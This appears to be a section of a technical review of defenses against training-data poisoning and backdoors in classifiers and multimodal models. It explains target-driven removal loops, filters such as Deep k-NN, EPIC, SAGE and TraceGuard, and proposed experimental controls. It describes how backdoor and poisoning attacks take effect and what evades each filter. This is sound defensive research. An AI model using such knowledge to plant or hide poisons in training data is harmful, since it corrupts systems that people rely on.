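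The defender also cannot tell from the ranking whether an attack has happened, because some candidate always comes first, even if the training data are clean. Hammoudeh and Lowd rank candidates because no fixed value can serve as an alarm when normal tail heaviness varies with the model, the data and the training settings. They tested only successful attacks, so their results give no false-alarm rate for clean training sets. Before anyone removes data, a person should check whether the model's label for the top candidate is wrong, especially since an attacker can deliberately trigger a false alarm.

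A later method, from *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, tests whether there was an attack by comparing the sets of plausible labels that two training sets support for the same input. In the paper's experiments, one training set was a poisoned copy of the other, and the test detected a gradient-matching attack on a single image.

### Computation and a shortcut

The defender has to compare every training example with every candidate at every saved checkpoint. The work is therefore proportional to

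number of parameters × training examples × checkpoints × candidates

Doubling both the training set and the list of candidates makes the search take four times as long. Even with shared training gradients, the search time grows with the length of the list.

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's image-poisoning tests, scoring each candidate took about 35 minutes on an old graphics processor. At that rate, the 451 candidates take about 11 days, and a list of 10,000 would take about eight months. Newer processors are much faster, and the work is easy to split among many machines because each score can be calculated independently. Searching every input that a busy service receives would still be impractical, so the defender needs a short list.

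For very large models, Hammoudeh and Lowd use a two-phase shortcut. The defender first ranks all the candidates using very few checkpoints, perhaps only the final one, and then recalculates the scores with all the checkpoints for only the candidates with the heaviest tails, for example the top 10%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd used this shortcut for text poisoning and saw no meaningful loss of performance. The full search over 126 candidates would take about 13 days on their processor. If the first phase uses one of the 12 checkpoints and the second examines 13 candidates, the search would take about two and a half days.

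If the first phase discards the target, the second phase cannot recover it. The tests with known targets showed that the best single checkpoint depends on the attack. For three pairs of classes in the image poisoning attack, the final checkpoint ranked the poisons with an AUPRC of only 0.60 to 0.84. The initial checkpoint is almost useless for a network trained from scratch, where it scored below 0.05 on image backdoors. A defender who does not know the attack would be safer using a few checkpoints spread across training in the first phase, even though this saves less time.

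## Removing, retraining and checking until the prediction changes

Once the defender has a target, from a complaint or from a search, they can start removing training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this in a loop that ends when the model stops giving the target the adversarial label. The defender needs the target and the label the model gave it, the training set, the saved checkpoints and the initial parameters from which training began. They also choose a cutoff for the anomaly score, which measures how far an example's influence on the target lies above the median. The loop has six steps:

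1. Run the current model on the target. If it no longer gives the adversarial label, stop.
2. Calculate the GAS score of every training example for the target, using the adversarial label.
3. Subtract the median from each score and divide by Q to get the anomaly scores.
4. Remove every example whose anomaly score is at or above the cutoff.
5. Retrain the model from the initial parameters on the remaining examples.
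6. Lower the cutoff if the schedule calls for it, and go back to step 1.

In the nine-score example, the attacked bird's two poisons had anomaly scores of 2.70 and 2.48, and the highest score among the clean photographs was 0.45. Suppose that the cutoff starts at 3 and falls by 0.25 per round, that retraining does not change the scores, and that the attack works as long as one poison is left. The rounds at 3 and 2.75 remove nothing, but the algorithm still retrains the model each time. The round at 2.5 removes one poison, and the round at 2.25 removes the other. By then the defender has retrained the model four times and lost no clean data. A cutoff of 0.4 would have removed both poisons in a single round, along with one clean photograph.

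The defender recalculates the scores in every round because influence estimates vary from one training run to the next, and the model may learn differently once some examples are gone. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, measured the benefit of re-scoring on a related problem, searching for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip one prediction of a simple two-class model. For film reviews, scoring once gave sets of 247 texts on average, and updating the model and scoring again reduced the average to 151.

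A defender with several targets can run the loop on each in turn, starting each time with the data left after the previous loop. If all the targets belong to one attack, the defender can instead average the influence scores over them and run a single loop.

### Choosing the cutoff

Hammoudeh and Lowd lower the cutoff according to a fixed schedule:

cutoff in round l = initial cutoff − step × (l ÷ rounds per step, rounded down)

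where l starts at 0. They used different settings for each attack:

| Attack | Initial cutoff | Step | Rounds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Image backdoor | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Text poisoning | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Image poisoning | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |

For image poisoning, the cutoff therefore goes 3, 2.75, 2.5 and so on. For the speech backdoor, it stays at 3 for four rounds before dropping to 2.75.

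Starting with a high cutoff and lowering it slowly keeps more clean data but takes more rounds. If the anomaly scores of the 24,950 clean photographs in the bird classifier's data followed a normal distribution, a cutoff of 3 would remove about 34 of them, 2.5 would remove about 155, and 2 would remove about 570. The image-poisoning loops actually removed only about five clean photographs on average, so high scores are probably rarer among clean photographs than they would be under a normal distribution.

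Each extra round repeats the scoring and the retraining, and scoring is slower. At 6.7 hours per scoring, four rounds would take more than a day, excluding retraining. The researchers chose the cutoffs to suit the computing time they had. A defender who doesn't know which attack they face can't tell which row of the table applies, and would be safer starting with a cutoff of 4 and accepting more rounds.

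### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran the loop on randomly chosen targets, with at least ten trials for each setting of an attack. They repeated the loop three times per trial for the poisoning attacks and five times for the backdoors. These are the averages:

| Attack | Score | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | ASR before | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
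| Speech backdoor | GAS | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Speech backdoor | GAS-L | 98.1% | 0.17% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | GAS | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
| Image backdoor | GAS-L | 92.3% | 0.73% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | GAS | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% | +0.2 |
| Text poisoning | GAS-L | 99.9% | 0.03% | 97.9% | +0.1 |
| Image poisoning | GAS | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 0.0 |
| Image poisoning | GAS-L | 58.6% | 0.03% | 77.9% | 0.0 |

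For image poisoning, the loop with GAS removed about 33 of the 50 poisons and 5 of the 24,950 clean photographs. For the image backdoor, it removed about 131 of 150 poisons and 49 of 9,850 clean photographs. For text, it removed nearly all 50 poisons and about 13 of 67,349 clean sentences, and for speech, about 25 poisons and 2 of 3,000 clean recordings. Most of the removed examples were poisons, from about 73% for the image backdoor to about 92% for speech. The small gains in accuracy on text probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

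Hammoudeh and Lowd also varied the number of poisons in two of the attacks. With 10 to 30 speech poisons, the loop removed at least 98.7% of them and at most 0.17% of the clean recordings, or about five. With 50 to 400 image poisons, it removed on average at most 0.26% of the clean photographs, or about 64, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. They write that the loop removed slightly more clean data when there were few poisons. The results for one of the two pairs of digits fit this claim, but the image results contradict it, since the largest losses of clean photographs (0.18% and 0.26%) came with 400 poisons.

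### Other inputs with the same trigger

A backdoor has many targets, but in these tests the loop examined only one. Removing the poisons behind that prediction still disabled most of the backdoor. For speech, the ASR over all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and 6.5% with GAS-L. For images, it fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L. This makes sense because the same poisons teach the model to respond to the trigger wherever it appears.

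Some of the triggered inputs that still get the adversarial label may be ordinary errors. The image backdoor tests have only two classes, so any misclassified triggered image gets that label. A classifier with 96.2% accuracy would make this mistake about 4% of the time even if the trigger had no effect, which could account for more than half of the 6.7%. The speech model has ten classes and 97.7% accuracy, so it would rarely choose one particular wrong digit by accident. Its remaining 4.7% is more likely to come from poisoned examples that were not removed.

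These figures are better evidence that the removals work than the result on the examined target, because the loop did not check the other inputs before it stopped.

### An attack success rate of zero

Hammoudeh and Lowd report an ASR of 0% on the examined target after the loop in all four attacks. They call this success guaranteed "tautologically" because the loop runs until the target's prediction changes. A defender who removed random examples and retrained until the label changed would also end with 0%.

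The new label may still be wrong in some of the tests. The text and image backdoor tests have two classes, so a target that loses the adversarial label must get the correct one. The image poisoning test has five classes and the speech test has ten, and Hammoudeh and Lowd do not report how often targets in these two tests went from one wrong label to another. Their suggested version for several targets is stricter because it continues until the model classifies every target correctly, but it requires the defender to know the correct labels.

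A changed label also does not prove that there was an attack. Yang and colleagues could often flip a prediction by removing a fairly small part of ordinary, unpoisoned training data. For film reviews, their method found a set of training examples to remove for almost 80% of test reviews, and retraining without that set flipped the prediction for 72 to 78% of all test reviews, depending on how they represented the text. For essay grades, it found a set for only about 10% of essays. In one case, removing a single hostile film review from the training data was enough to flip the prediction for a favourable one, which the model had labelled negative, apparently because the two shared words such as "sex" and "drugs".

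Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, changed labels instead of removing examples, and found that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction. Both groups studied two-class models with a convex loss, so their numbers may not hold for deep networks. Removing a few examples could also change a wrong prediction that poisoning didn't cause. Inspecting the removed examples would give better evidence of an attack, for instance if they share a trigger or contain strange sentences with no clear topic.

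### Poisons left in the training set

The image poisoning loop left about 17 of the 50 poisons in the data on average. The share it removed differed greatly between pairs of classes:

| True label → adversarial label | ASR before | AUPRC of GAS | Poisons removed with GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird → dog | 91.4% | 0.892 | 72.1% |
| Dog → bird | 80.0% | 0.848 | 54.1% |
| Frog → deer | 60.0% | 0.962 | 36.0% |
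| Deer → frog | 80.0% | 0.888 | 88.9% |

Poor ranking does not explain the low shares of poisons removed. GAS ranked the poisons best for frogs labelled as deer, yet the loop removed the fewest there, leaving 32 of the 50, because it stopped once the target's label changed.

One possible reason is that the poisons in a convex polytope attack work together. In the earlier example with three poisons, removing C leaves only the line segment from A to B, and the target at (3, 0.6) is not on it. A last layer can then label both remaining poisons "dog" and the target "bird". Removing some of the 50 poisons may similarly leave the target outside the polytope formed by the rest, even if many remain.

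In the tests with more poisons, the number left behind would have been large enough for a whole attack. With 400 poisons aimed at birds, the loop with GAS removed 68.1% and left about 128, while 50 had been enough to make the attack work in 93.8% of trials in the same series. The 128 leftovers were presumably the least influential, so they may have been much weaker than 50 fresh poisons. The attack might also have failed in the last retraining partly by luck.

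A faster version of the loop also indicates how many poisons must be removed. Hammoudeh and Lowd used it in an experiment where the standard loop took too long. The defender scores and sorts the training examples once, then removes the top-ranked ones, doubling the number with each retraining. If the search starts with one example, it reaches 128 by the eighth retraining.

In attacks where a trigger made the model label cars as dogs, the faster version removed 47 to 68% of the poisons and practically no clean data. The standard loop removed 93 to 100% of the poisons and 0.26 to 0.67% of the clean photographs in the same attacks. So the standard loop often removes more poisons than it needs to change the label of one target. With a backdoor, the extra removals probably help protect the other triggered inputs. The good results on those inputs come from the standard loop, and the faster version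 may protect them less.

### How much could be luck?

The same poisons can work with one random seed and fail with another, so an attack may fail on any retraining even if no poisons have been removed. Suppose an attack survives each retraining with probability 0.6 and the defender removes nothing. The chance that it survives three retrainings is 0.6³, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, the adversarial label would disappear at least once, and the loop would stop and count as a success.

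This could happen early in a real run. In the nine-score example, the first two rounds retrained the model on unchanged data because the cutoff was still above every score. With the same survival probability, the loop would have a 64% chance of ending before it removed any poisons.

The attack on frogs had an ASR of exactly 60%, and the loop removed few of its poisons. These two facts may not be connected, because the 60% is a rate over targets, and the calculation needs a rate over retrainings for one target. Suppose the attack always works on half of the frogs and works on the other half in 20% of training runs, which also gives an ASR of 60%. The defender runs the loop only where the attack has worked, and the attack would always work on five out of six of those frogs. The chance that at least one of three retrainings breaks the attack without any removals is then only about 17%.

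Real attacks vary between targets in this way. *MetaPoison* attacked 20 airplane images with poisoned frog images and trained the victim's model at least 12 times for each target. Success rates differed greatly between targets, as they did in the gradient-matching tests by Xu and colleagues. The loop would rarely end by luck if the attack worked on a target in every training run, but it could easily do so if the attack usually failed.

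If many of the loops ended by luck, the defender should have removed fewer poisons where the original ASR was low. Three of the four pairs in the image poisoning test fit this, with 72% of poisons removed at an ASR of 91%, 54% at 80% and 36% at 60%. The deer pair does not fit, because the loop removed 89% of the poisons at an ASR of only 80%. The deer result also shows that Hammoudeh and Lowd did not create the pattern by counting each failed attack as a trial with no poisons removed, since the average for deer could then have been no higher than 80%.

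The tests with different numbers of poisons do not show the pattern. The lowest ASR in that series was 43.8%, for 400 poisons aimed at dogs, and the loop with GAS still removed 64% of them. At the highest ASR, 93.8% for 50 poisons aimed at birds, it removed 38%. In the main test, which had the same number of poisons, the same pair of classes and a similar ASR, it removed 72%. The averages differ too much between these two similar experiments to show how much luck contributed. An easily broken attack would also produce the pattern without luck, because the defender would need to remove fewer poisons.

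Luck may have shortened some of the image-poisoning loops, but this is an inference, and Hammoudeh and Lowd do not report a test of it. Repeating each loop three or five times makes the averages steadier, but every repeat still stops at the first retraining that changes the prediction. They compared influence-based removal with random removal only on clean data. They do not report retraining poisoned models without removing anything, or how many rounds the loops took.

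A suitable control would retrain the poisoned model as many times as the loop did, in one set of runs with nothing removed and in another with the same number of random examples removed. Fixing the random seeds, as Geiping and colleagues do when they compare different methods on the same attack, would make the comparison more precise. If the adversarial label disappeared much less often in the control runs than in the loop, the loop's removals would explain the difference.

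The speech backdoor is unlikely to have stopped working by luck. The attack worked on 99.8% of targets, so even if the failures were spread evenly, three retrainings would break it by chance less than 1% of the time. The loop also removed nearly all the poisons, and the trigger stopped working on most of the inputs the loop had not examined. The evidence for text poisoning is similar, with an attack success rate of 97.9% and almost every poison removed. Luck is mainly a concern for image poisoning, where the attack is less reliable and many poisons remain. If someone later trains a new model on that sanitized data, the leftover poisons could work again.

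### Repairs without repeated retraining

Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest two ways to avoid retraining. One uses the ability of some learning systems to delete an example's effect from a trained model with a mathematical guarantee. The defender could do this instead of step 5.

The other suggestion is a correction table. Once an analyst has worked out the target's correct label, the defender can add a rule that overrides the model for that input. In the running example, the table would contain one photograph and the label "bird". The defender loses no clean data and does not have to find any poisons.

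This works well if the target is a single fixed file, but the table covers only inputs that someone has entered. A new photograph of the same bird would not match, and the poisons might still affect it. Feature collision poisons probably would not, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that even mirroring the target usually stopped the attack. For a backdoor, the defender would need a rule that recognises the trigger, such as the white noise in the speech attack. The poisons also stay in the training set, so the defender would have to keep the rule for every later model trained on the same data.

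## What removal costs: clean data lost and test accuracy

Target-driven removal requires a known wrong prediction. Without one, a defender can still filter the whole training set, as most sanitization defences do. Because the defender doesn't know which prediction the attacker wants to change, this filtering tends to discard many more clean photographs than target-driven removal does. The effect on accuracy is harder to measure than the number of photographs lost. A recent comparison of several filters includes changes in accuracy that the lost photographs cannot explain.

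### Choosing what to remove without a target

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) removes a training example when its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. A feature collision poison labelled "dog" lies among images of birds, so most of its neighbours are labelled "bird" and it is removed. Other poisons nearby are also labelled "dog", so k should be more than twice the number of poisons to keep them from forming a majority. The defender does not know that number, and Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of examples in a class. If k is much larger, the neighbourhood includes examples from other classes and the defence starts to remove clean data.

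EPIC removes examples while the model is training. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, first looked for the smallest group of poisons that would still make an attack succeed. Against a model trained from scratch, the attack needed only about 40 of its 500 gradient-matching poisons, or 8%, compared with around 90% in transfer learning. They attribute the low figure to the limit on pixel changes, which allows only a few pictures to imitate the target's gradient closely. Each of these pictures starts from a different photograph, so its gradient moves away from its class along a different path and becomes isolated.

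To find isolated gradients, EPIC first trains the model normally for 10 to 30 epochs. It then selects 10 to 30% of the data as medoids, which are representative examples chosen from each class so that every other example's gradient is close to that of a medoid. EPIC drops each medoid that is not the nearest one to any other example and continues training on the remaining data. It repeats the selection every few epochs, so the number of removed examples grows during training.

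*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) instead aims to pick a small set of examples that is certain to be clean. Many defences need such a set to compare the rest of the data with, and the paper found that a single poison among 100 such examples could make one detector useless. The method splits the data so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other, on the theory that training on clean data does little to help a model predict poisons. It gives each example a weight and selects those with the highest weights. In the paper's tests, the selected set often contained no poisons.

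SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, compares each training example with a few that somebody has checked. The comparison uses a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs in 100 classes. The defender scores each unchecked example i against the checked examples j:

poison score of i = sum of exp(τ × sim(i, j)) × vⱼ ÷ sum of exp(τ × sim(i, j))

Both sums run over all the checked examples. The term sim is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' features, and vⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a confirmed clean example. The extractor learns τ during training, and τ sets how much more weight the closest examples get. The score is the weighted share of poisons among the checked examples, and the defender removes every picture that scores 0.5 or more.

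Suppose τ is 13, about the value in one of Han and colleagues' tests, and the defender has confirmed two poisoned dogs and two clean examples from each of ten classes. An unchecked poison has a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned dogs, 0.75 to the clean dogs and 0.2 to everything else. It scores 0.87, so the defender removes it. An ordinary dog has a similarity of 0.7 to the poisoned dogs, 0.75 to the clean dogs and 0.2 to everything else. It scores 0.34 and stays. But if the checked set contained no clean dogs, the same ordinary dog would score 0.99 and be removed, because the poisons would be the only dogs to compare it with.

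This probably explains why the choice of clean examples matters so much. In one test, Han and colleagues found that SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the checked set covered all classes equally, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew it at random.

Finding two confirmed poisons may be the hard part. If 1% of the images are poisons, a defender with a perfect test would have to check about 200 random images on average to find two. Visual inspection is much less accurate. The professional inspectors who missed over 86% of clean-label poisons in Zeng and colleagues' study also flagged 9% of the clean images. At those rates, inspecting 10,000 images would turn up about 14 of the 100 poisons and about 900 false alarms.

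### The SAGE comparison

Han and colleagues tested these four filters on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among 50,000 training images and 20 trials per setting. In the feature collision and bullseye polytope attacks, the victim trained only the last layer of a network whose feature extractor the attacker knew. In the gradient matching attack, the victim trained the whole network from scratch. The table gives averages for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

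| Attack | Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | None | 0 | 0 | 25% | 94.6% |
| | SAGE | 769 | 497 | 0% | 93.9% |
| | Deep k-NN | 273 | 85 | 10% | 94.3% |
| | Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 42 | 25% | 92.6% |
| | EPIC | 9,190 | 454 | 0% | 94.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| | SAGE | 832 | 496 | 0% | 93.8% |
| | Deep k-NN | 363 | 176 | 0% | 93.9% |
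| | Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 84 | 35% | 92.4% |
| | EPIC | 9,237 | 481 | 15% | 94.6% |
| Gradient matching | None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| | SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| | Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| | Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| | EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons in every attack. It also did so at pixel limits of 8 and 22, where it removed 827 to 995 images in total, including 482 to 500 poisons, and left an attack success rate of at most 5%. Training the extractor takes about half an hour, and filtering 50,000 images then takes four minutes.

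Meta-Sift did worst, but the test was hardly fair. Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 images with the lowest weights. A method that reliably picks out the cleanest images may be much less reliable at picking out the most suspicious ones. It still found roughly four to eight times as many poisons in these settings as random removal would have, since 1,000 random images would contain about ten.

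Against gradient matching, SAGE and EPIC reached the same ASR, but SAGE removed about 417 clean images and EPIC removed about 20,115. EPIC still caught fewer poisons than random removal would have. Yang and colleagues' work suggests a possible reason, as they found that poisons that fail to imitate the target have similar gradients and so form clusters, which EPIC keeps. If only about 40 of the 500 poisons make the attack succeed, the 60 that EPIC removed may have included most of them, but this is a guess because Han and colleagues do not report which poisons EPIC removed.

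Clean-label backdoors were harder for SAGE. It cut their ASR from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%, while accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.9%. FLARE, a filter that divides the training set into two clusters and discards one of them, cut the ASR of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but models trained on the remaining data were only 46 to 55% accurate.

### Changes that the lost data cannot explain

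Deep k-NN's results for gradient matching are puzzling. At a pixel limit of 8, it removed an average of 205 images, only 19 of them poisons. Yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%.

The fall in ASR, from 15 successes in 20 trials to two, is too large to be luck. The 19 poisons could have been important ones, since the attack may depend on only a few. But Yang and colleagues also tested Deep k-NN against gradient matching, using 100 poisoned datasets and a shorter training run, and the ASR fell only from 25% to 21%.

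The fall in accuracy is even harder to attribute to the filter. Deep k-NN removed about 187 clean images, less than 0.4% of the clean data, at every pixel limit and for all three attacks. Accuracy stayed within a point of the undefended model's when the victim trained only the last layer, but dropped by about five points when it trained from scratch. In Yang and colleagues' test, where the victim also trained from scratch, Deep k-NN lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

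All the defended models in the gradient-matching tests had accuracies between 87.9% and 91.2%, whether the filter had removed 205 images or 20,000. The lost data probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because that would mean removing the first 0.4% of the training set lowered accuracy by five points and removing the next 40% lowered it by only about two more. The Tiny ImageNet results also suggest this. SAGE removed 187 of the 100,000 training images and ended at 61.7% accuracy, Deep k-NN removed 220 and ended at 55.8%, and EPIC removed about 40,000 and ended at 55.7%.

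The most likely explanation is that some of the defended models were not trained in the same way as the undefended ones. This could also explain part of the fall in ASR, because gradient matching is sensitive to how the victim trains. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, undefended models trained for 40 epochs had lower accuracy than those trained for 200 (92.5% versus 95.0%) and a lower ASR (25% versus 45%).

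Han and colleagues do not describe any such difference, and they give the same settings for all the gradient-matching models. For the backdoor tests, however, they explicitly say that they kept one training recipe throughout so that differences would reflect the attack and the defence. Those models also trained from scratch, and the ones trained on data filtered by SAGE lost at most 2.4 points of accuracy. So SAGE's removals do not normally lower accuracy by five points, and its ASR of 5% for gradient matching may be partly due to the training as well as to the 480 poisons it found.

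### Removing the same number at random

A control like the one suggested for the removal loop would separate these causes. The experimenter trains one model on the filtered data, one on the data with the same number of examples removed at random, and one on all the data, keeping everything else the same. For Deep k-NN, the random version would remove 205 of the 50,000 images, including about two poisons. If that model also had an ASR near 10% and an accuracy near 90%, neither change would be due to Deep k-NN. Han and colleagues do not report this control.

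In their 2019 tests, Peri and colleagues took attacks that worked without a defence and removed 10% of the training examples at random. This stopped 12.5% of the feature collision attacks and 33.2% of the convex polytope attacks. Each polytope attack used only five poisons, so the chance of removing at least one was about 41%, and losing one may be enough to leave the target outside the polytope. Deep k-NN stopped every attack in these tests, so its success clearly wasn't due only to discarding data. But a defence that stopped a third of the polytope attacks would have done no better than random removal.

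*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters the training data of models that learn from pictures paired with text. It looks for examples whose neighbours among the pictures do not match their neighbours among the texts, and for phrases that recur in such examples. It then removes examples that several of these measures rank as suspicious. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data.

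For three of the attacks, all of them backdoors, Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with removing the same number of examples in other ways. They also tested removing all the poisons and nothing else, which a defender cannot do. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the performance on clean inputs, averaged over three random seeds.

| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
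|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% / 39.5% | 67.2% / 58.0% | 88.7% / 98.1% |
| Same number, at random | 28.4% / 39.8% | 57.5% / 58.2% | 88.8% / 95.5% |
| Same number, by ordinary quality scores | 26.8% / 37.2% | 62.0% / 58.0% | 87.9% / 98.5% |
| TraceGuard's choice | 1.6% / 50.3% | 0.1% / 58.3% | 4.2% / 94.5% |
| All poisons and nothing else | 1.3% / 51.6% | 0.1% / 58.0% | 5.6% / 94.1% |

Random removal lowered the ASR by at most ten points, while TraceGuard lowered it by 33 to 84 points. Here the larger drop clearly came from the choice of examples. Random removal's results on the Text-Guided Backdoor varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 points, but the gap on the other two attacks is far larger than the variation between seeds.

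The last row of the table also shows that accuracy can fall without any loss of clean data. On BadCLIP++, performance on clean inputs fell from 98.1% to 94.1% when Li and colleagues removed only poisons. For two attacks on models that generate text about pictures, removing only the poisons reduced performance from about 90% to 70%. The poisons in these attacks are plausible pairs of pictures and text, so the models may have been learning something useful from them. On the Text-Guided Backdoor, removing the poisons instead raised performance by 12 points.

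Losing clean data can also make an attack stronger. TraceGuard removed about 91% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still worked. In a follow-up with a single random seed, the ASR was 81% with nothing removed and 79% when Li and colleagues removed only the poisons TraceGuard found. It rose to 92% when they also removed the clean examples TraceGuard flagged, and to 94% when they removed random clean examples and no poisons. This fits the idea that clean examples help to outweigh the poisons. One seed is weak evidence, but it suggests that a filter that misses some poisons and discards a lot of clean data could leave the defender worse off than no filter at all.

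A filter that runs on every dataset also removes clean data when there is no attack. TraceGuard removed 5 to 10% of the data from unpoisoned collections with a single source, and 20% from a collection with mixed sources. Target-driven removal avoids most of this loss because it starts only after somebody has found a suspicious prediction.

### When losing clean data hurts

Yang and colleagues' results for EPIC show how much depends on the kind of training. When the victim trained only the last layer, or fine-tuned the whole of a pretrained network, accuracy after filtering was about 0.1 points higher than before. When the victim trained from scratch, it fell, and it fell further as EPIC used more medoids and so had more candidates for removal:

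| Share of data chosen as medoids | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

Raising the setting from 10% to 30% prevented fewer than two additional attacks per hundred and lowered accuracy by more than five points. The mildest of the three settings is probably the best for most purposes.

Part of the difference between the two kinds of training is how much the model has to learn. The last layer of the network in Han and colleagues' transfer tests has about 5,000 weights, and 40,000 images are plenty to train them. A network trained from scratch has to learn millions of parameters from the same images.

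The transfer tests may also understate how much removal lowers test accuracy. Classifiers built on the frozen extractors reached almost 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the extractors had very likely learned from CIFAR-10 photographs, perhaps including those the filter later removed. A defender who fine-tunes a network on a new kind of data, where the removed examples are the only ones of their sort, would not have this protection.

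The effect on test accuracy also depends on which examples are removed. Hammoudeh and Lowd, citing a 2020 paper by Feldman and Zhang, attribute deep networks' ability to learn rare cases to memorisation. Removing the only photograph of a hairless dog from the training set may leave the network unable to recognise other hairless dogs, while removing one of a thousand photographs of golden retrievers would make almost no difference.

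Filters for unusual examples are likely to remove the hairless dog. EPIC drops it if its gradient is isolated, and Deep k-NN drops it if its neighbours in feature space are cats. A target-driven defence removes it only if it has an unusually strong influence on the target's wrong label. Hammoudeh and Lowd count this as an advantage, since outliers that help with other inputs stay in the training set.

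Small classes have a similar problem under Deep k-NN. If a class has 20 examples and k is 100, at most 19 of an example's neighbours can share its label, so a larger class nearby can easily outvote them. The defence also began to fail against poisons when Peri and colleagues shrank the target's class below about 70% of the size of the others, because there were too few clean examples around the poisons to outvote them. Duplicating the small class's images until all classes were the same size solved this, and it raised test accuracy by 8% where the imbalance was severe.

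Overall accuracy can stay almost the same when a model gets much worse on rare cases. If 1% of test images show unusual cases, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40% after filtering, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which many researchers would ignore. A defender who cares about these cases has to test them separately. None of these studies reports accuracy on rare examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd don't report it for their own defence either, although their defence discards only a few clean examples, which limits the possible damage.

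### How the costs compare with target-driven removal

Hammoudeh and Lowd compare their method with Deep k-NN on the convex polytope attack. They report that their method removed at most 0.03% of clean data, and they quote Peri and colleagues' figure of 4.3% for Deep k-NN, a difference they describe as two orders of magnitude. In Han and colleagues' tests, however, Deep k-NN removed less than 1% of the training set, including the poisons.

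The figures refer to different datasets. Peri and colleagues' 4.3% is a share of a 500-image fine-tuning set, or about 21 photographs. Target-driven removal lost five to seven photographs out of 24,950, about a quarter to a third as many.

The rate itself may have been higher in the 500-image test because the feature extractor had never seen those images; the size of the set does not explain it. Networks of this kind misclassify about 6% of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, so it is not surprising that 4.3% of the test's images ended up among neighbours with another label. In their feature collision test, Peri and colleagues applied the filter to images the network had already trained on. It removed only 0.6% of the clean ones, even though the network's test accuracy was 74.6%. A network places images it has learned close to others with the same label, so few of them lose the vote. The low rate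 in Han and colleagues' study may have the same cause.

No study has yet compared target-driven removal with the newer filters. Han and colleagues compare SAGE with seven other defences, but none of them starts from a known target. In separate tests, target-driven removal lost about five clean photographs and SAGE lost 272 to 506. These counts are not directly comparable, because SAGE was tested on twice as much data with ten times as many poisons. It also removed nearly all of those poisons, whereas the target-driven loop stopped with a third of the polytope poisons still in place. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not include gradient matching among the attacks they tested.

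The defenders also start with different information. One has a wrong prediction and saved checkpoints, and the other has two confirmed poisons and 20 confirmed clean images. A fair comparison would test both defenses on the same poisoned datasets with the same random seeds, and would compare each with removing an equal number of training examples at random. It would also count the work of finding the target or confirming the poisons.

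A defender might also run a target-driven loop first and then SAGE. Han and colleagues mention incident response as a source of confirmed poisons, and the examples the loop removes would be a good place to look for them. Once an analyst had confirmed two, SAGE could search for the poisons still in the data.

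## Tracing wrong outputs in newer methods and in language models

Hammoudeh and Lowd's loop starts from a wrong prediction, scores every training example separately and retrains the model in each round. Other researchers also start from a wrong prediction but change the later steps. For image classifiers, they have judged whole groups of examples, compared several versions of the target, and repaired the trained model instead of training a new one. Language models need larger changes because they output text and cost far more to train.

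### Discarding the innocent data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, work by elimination. They want to trace poisons to their source, such as a dishonest data supplier, so they need to find nearly all of them without accusing anyone wrongly. Because a single poison has little effect on its own, they test groups:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient that would make the network forget it. The loss for this gradient compares the network's output with equal probabilities for all labels, and the gradient covers only the last layer.
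2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model until it gives equal probabilities on that cluster but its usual answers on the rest of the data.
4. Measure the copy's loss on the target with the adversarial label. If the loss has not risen, the cluster is innocent. Set it aside and divide the remaining examples again.

The procedure ends when the defender can set nothing more aside, and whatever is left counts as poison. The test in step 4 works because training on clean data makes the adversarial label less likely, so a model that forgets some clean data should become more certain of that label. In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the loss on the target started at 0.09, so the model gave the adversarial label a probability of 91%. Forgetting a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), while forgetting a cluster of poisons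 raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

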